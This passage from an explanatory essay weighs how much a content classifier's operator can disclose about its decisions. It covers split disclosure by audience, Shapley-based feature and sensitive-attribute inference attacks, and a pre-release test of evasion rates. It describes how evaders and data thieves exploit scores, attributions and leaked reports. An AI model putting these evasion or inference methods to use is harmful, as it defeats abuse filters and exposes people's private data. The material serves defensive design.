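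Even a visible change to an explanation can leave most of the information an attacker uses. The failed perturbation, for example, barely affected the accuracy of copies of classifiers for house numbers and for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that researchers often test defences against a fixed attacker. A real attacker might average several replies or compute their own explanations.

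Faithful Defense takes a more promising approach to user notices because it limits an explanation without making it false. The operator of the three-feature scam filter could do something similar by telling a sender that the filter blocks any message with both a link and a payment word, whatever the account's age. This is true because the two features together score 0.60 and the threshold is 0.55. The statement doesn't reveal the score or how the filter treats a link from a new account. But an evader would still conclude that he should remove one of the two features, and removing the payment word gets his message through.

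### Different explanations for different readers

An operator doesn't have to choose one explanation for everyone. Cofone and Strandburg argue for disclosure that is staged, partial, passed through an intermediary or divided by audience, because different people use the information for different purposes. For a content classifier, the division could look like this:

| Reader | What the operator releases | Main remaining risk |
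|---|---|---|
| Moderators and engineers | Full attributions, scores and background data | Staff may leak them |
| Affected user | The rule and the passage that broke it | An evader receives the same notice |
| Auditors | Error rates and other aggregates, with access to test the classifier where necessary | Detailed aggregates may reveal the cues |

Engineers need the full attribution to find faults, and moderators may need it to judge an appeal. Staff log in, so the operator can record which reports they open, but outsiders can share whatever they receive.

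The affected user gets enough information to understand the decision and respond to it. If she appeals, a moderator can consult the full attribution on her behalf, so the operator doesn't have to send it to her. But this takes staff time, and she has to trust the moderator's reading.

The rule and passage still help an evader, as the scammer's corrected link showed. The operator can reduce this risk by choosing a passage that contains the violation, if there is one, rather than one that contains only a cue. The violation and the cue are the same in a post that publishes someone's phone number, but they often differ in a fake invoice. Even then, the law may require the operator to mention a cue it relied on.

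Publishing aggregates can also help an evader. The attacker in the XRand experiment added up SHAP values over many files to find the features that mattered most overall, and a published table of average attributions would save an attacker that work. An operator can publish error rates and give the more detailed aggregates to auditors in confidence. To verify an explanation, auditors also need to choose their own test messages, because a dishonest operator could select data that hides a feature's influence.

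### When someone else obtains the explanation

Giving different explanations to different audiences fails if a report leaks. The plumber might post hers on a trade forum, or a thief might copy the operator's files. Anyone who read the leaked report could then learn about her as well as the classifier.

Attributions can reveal the input values they were computed from. Suppose a linear filter lowers the score by 0.002 for each day of an account's age, and the average account is 400 days old. If a leaked report gives account age an attribution of +0.70, the account must be 350 days younger than average, or 50 days old. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that exact Shapley values let an attacker reconstruct the inputs of a linear regression without error.

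Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, showed that approximate values can be enough for more complicated models. They considered explanation reports that contained Shapley values but not the private data. The attacker sent 100 inputs of his own to the service to learn how inputs and Shapley values were related, then used this to interpret someone else's report.

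Luo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover private features from explanation tools made by Google, Microsoft and IBM, using six real datasets and four types of model. An attacker with similar data to learn from recovered the features with an average deviation of about 10%. Without such data, the attacker recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average deviation of 14%. The data was tabular, so the results apply more directly to account properties than to the words of a message.

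The attack recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones, according to Oksuz and colleagues' summary. A report shortened to its top few features would therefore still include the most exposed ones. Random sampling errors don't reliably protect the sender either. Luo and colleagues argue that Shapley values still contain information about the inputs as long as these errors vary less than the values themselves.

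An explanation can reveal information that the classifier never received. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained an attack model to guess people's race and sex from attributions. The attack's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex when the classifier's data included these attributes, and still 0.83 and 0.77 when both were removed.

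High F1 scores can partly reflect an uneven dataset. If 85% of people belong to the group the attacker is looking for, guessing that group every time gives an F1 score of 0.92. The stronger evidence is that attacks using explanations did better than earlier ones that used only the classifier's predictions.

Operators should therefore protect explanation reports as they would other personal data. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting the reports, restricting access to people who need them, keeping audit logs and limiting how long the operator stores them. Deleting a report early could hinder an appeal, since a moderator may need it months later. A notice that gives only the rule and the passage avoids much of the privacy problem, because the sender wrote the passage herself.

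### A test to run before release

An operator can measure whether an explanation helps honest senders more than evaders by testing it on both. The test should vary only the form of the reply:

1. Choose one group of attackers and give them the same sample messages, software and knowledge of the filter. Let them compute their own explanations if real attackers could.
2. Set a budget of submissions, accounts and days.
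3. Randomly assign each attacker to one form of reply: a decision, a reason code, a score or an attribution. The operator can add any other form it is considering.
4. Count the submissions each attacker needs to get a message through. Have people check that the message still breaks the rule.
5. Give the same forms of reply to honest senders whose messages the filter wrongly blocked. Record how many correct the message or win an appeal, and how long they take.

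An attacker who wins an appeal has also evaded the filter, so the operator should count that appeal as an evasion. The marginal leakage of extra information is the difference in evasion between attackers who see it and attackers who see only decisions.

In a hypothetical example with the scam filter, the scammer's invoice has 20 details he could change, such as a payment phrase or the form of a link. The filter will let the invoice through only if he changes two particular details. He can't change more than two at once without making his victims suspicious.

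An evader who sees only decisions has to try the 190 possible pairs of details at random. A reason code narrows the search to eight details, and a highlighted passage narrows it to five. If he sees scores, he can change one detail at a time, find the two changes that lower the score, and combine them. An attribution identifies both details immediately. The evasion figures in the table follow from these assumptions, but the last column is invented, because only a real test could supply those values.

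| Reply | Average submissions to evade | Evaders who succeed within 5 | Evaders who succeed within 20 | Honest senders who correct the message or win an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 95.5 | 3% | 11% | 20% |
| Reason code | 14.5 | 18% | 71% | 35% |
| Score | About 15 | 3% | 100% | 25% |
| Highlighted passage | 5.5 | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| Attribution | 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In this example, a bare decision lets the fewest evaders through at either budget, but it also helps the fewest honest senders. Which of the other forms is safest depends on the budget. With 20 submissions, the score helps this scammer more than the reason code does. With five, the score hardly helps him, because he runs out of attempts before he finds both details. A cleverer search would make better use of the scores, so the operator should test against the best attackers it can find. Query limits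 and coarsening work better together here, since the passage would offer no protection against an evader with 20 attempts.

The operator also needs to know what share of the senders it blocks are honest. Suppose it allows five submissions and is choosing between showing the reason code and showing the passage. If 950 of every 1,000 blocked senders are scammers and everyone tries again, showing the passage lets about 305 more scammers through and helps about 18 more honest senders. If half of the blocked senders are honest, it lets about 161 more scammers through and helps 175 more honest senders. The operator would still have to decide how many genuine invoices must get through to justify one successful scam.
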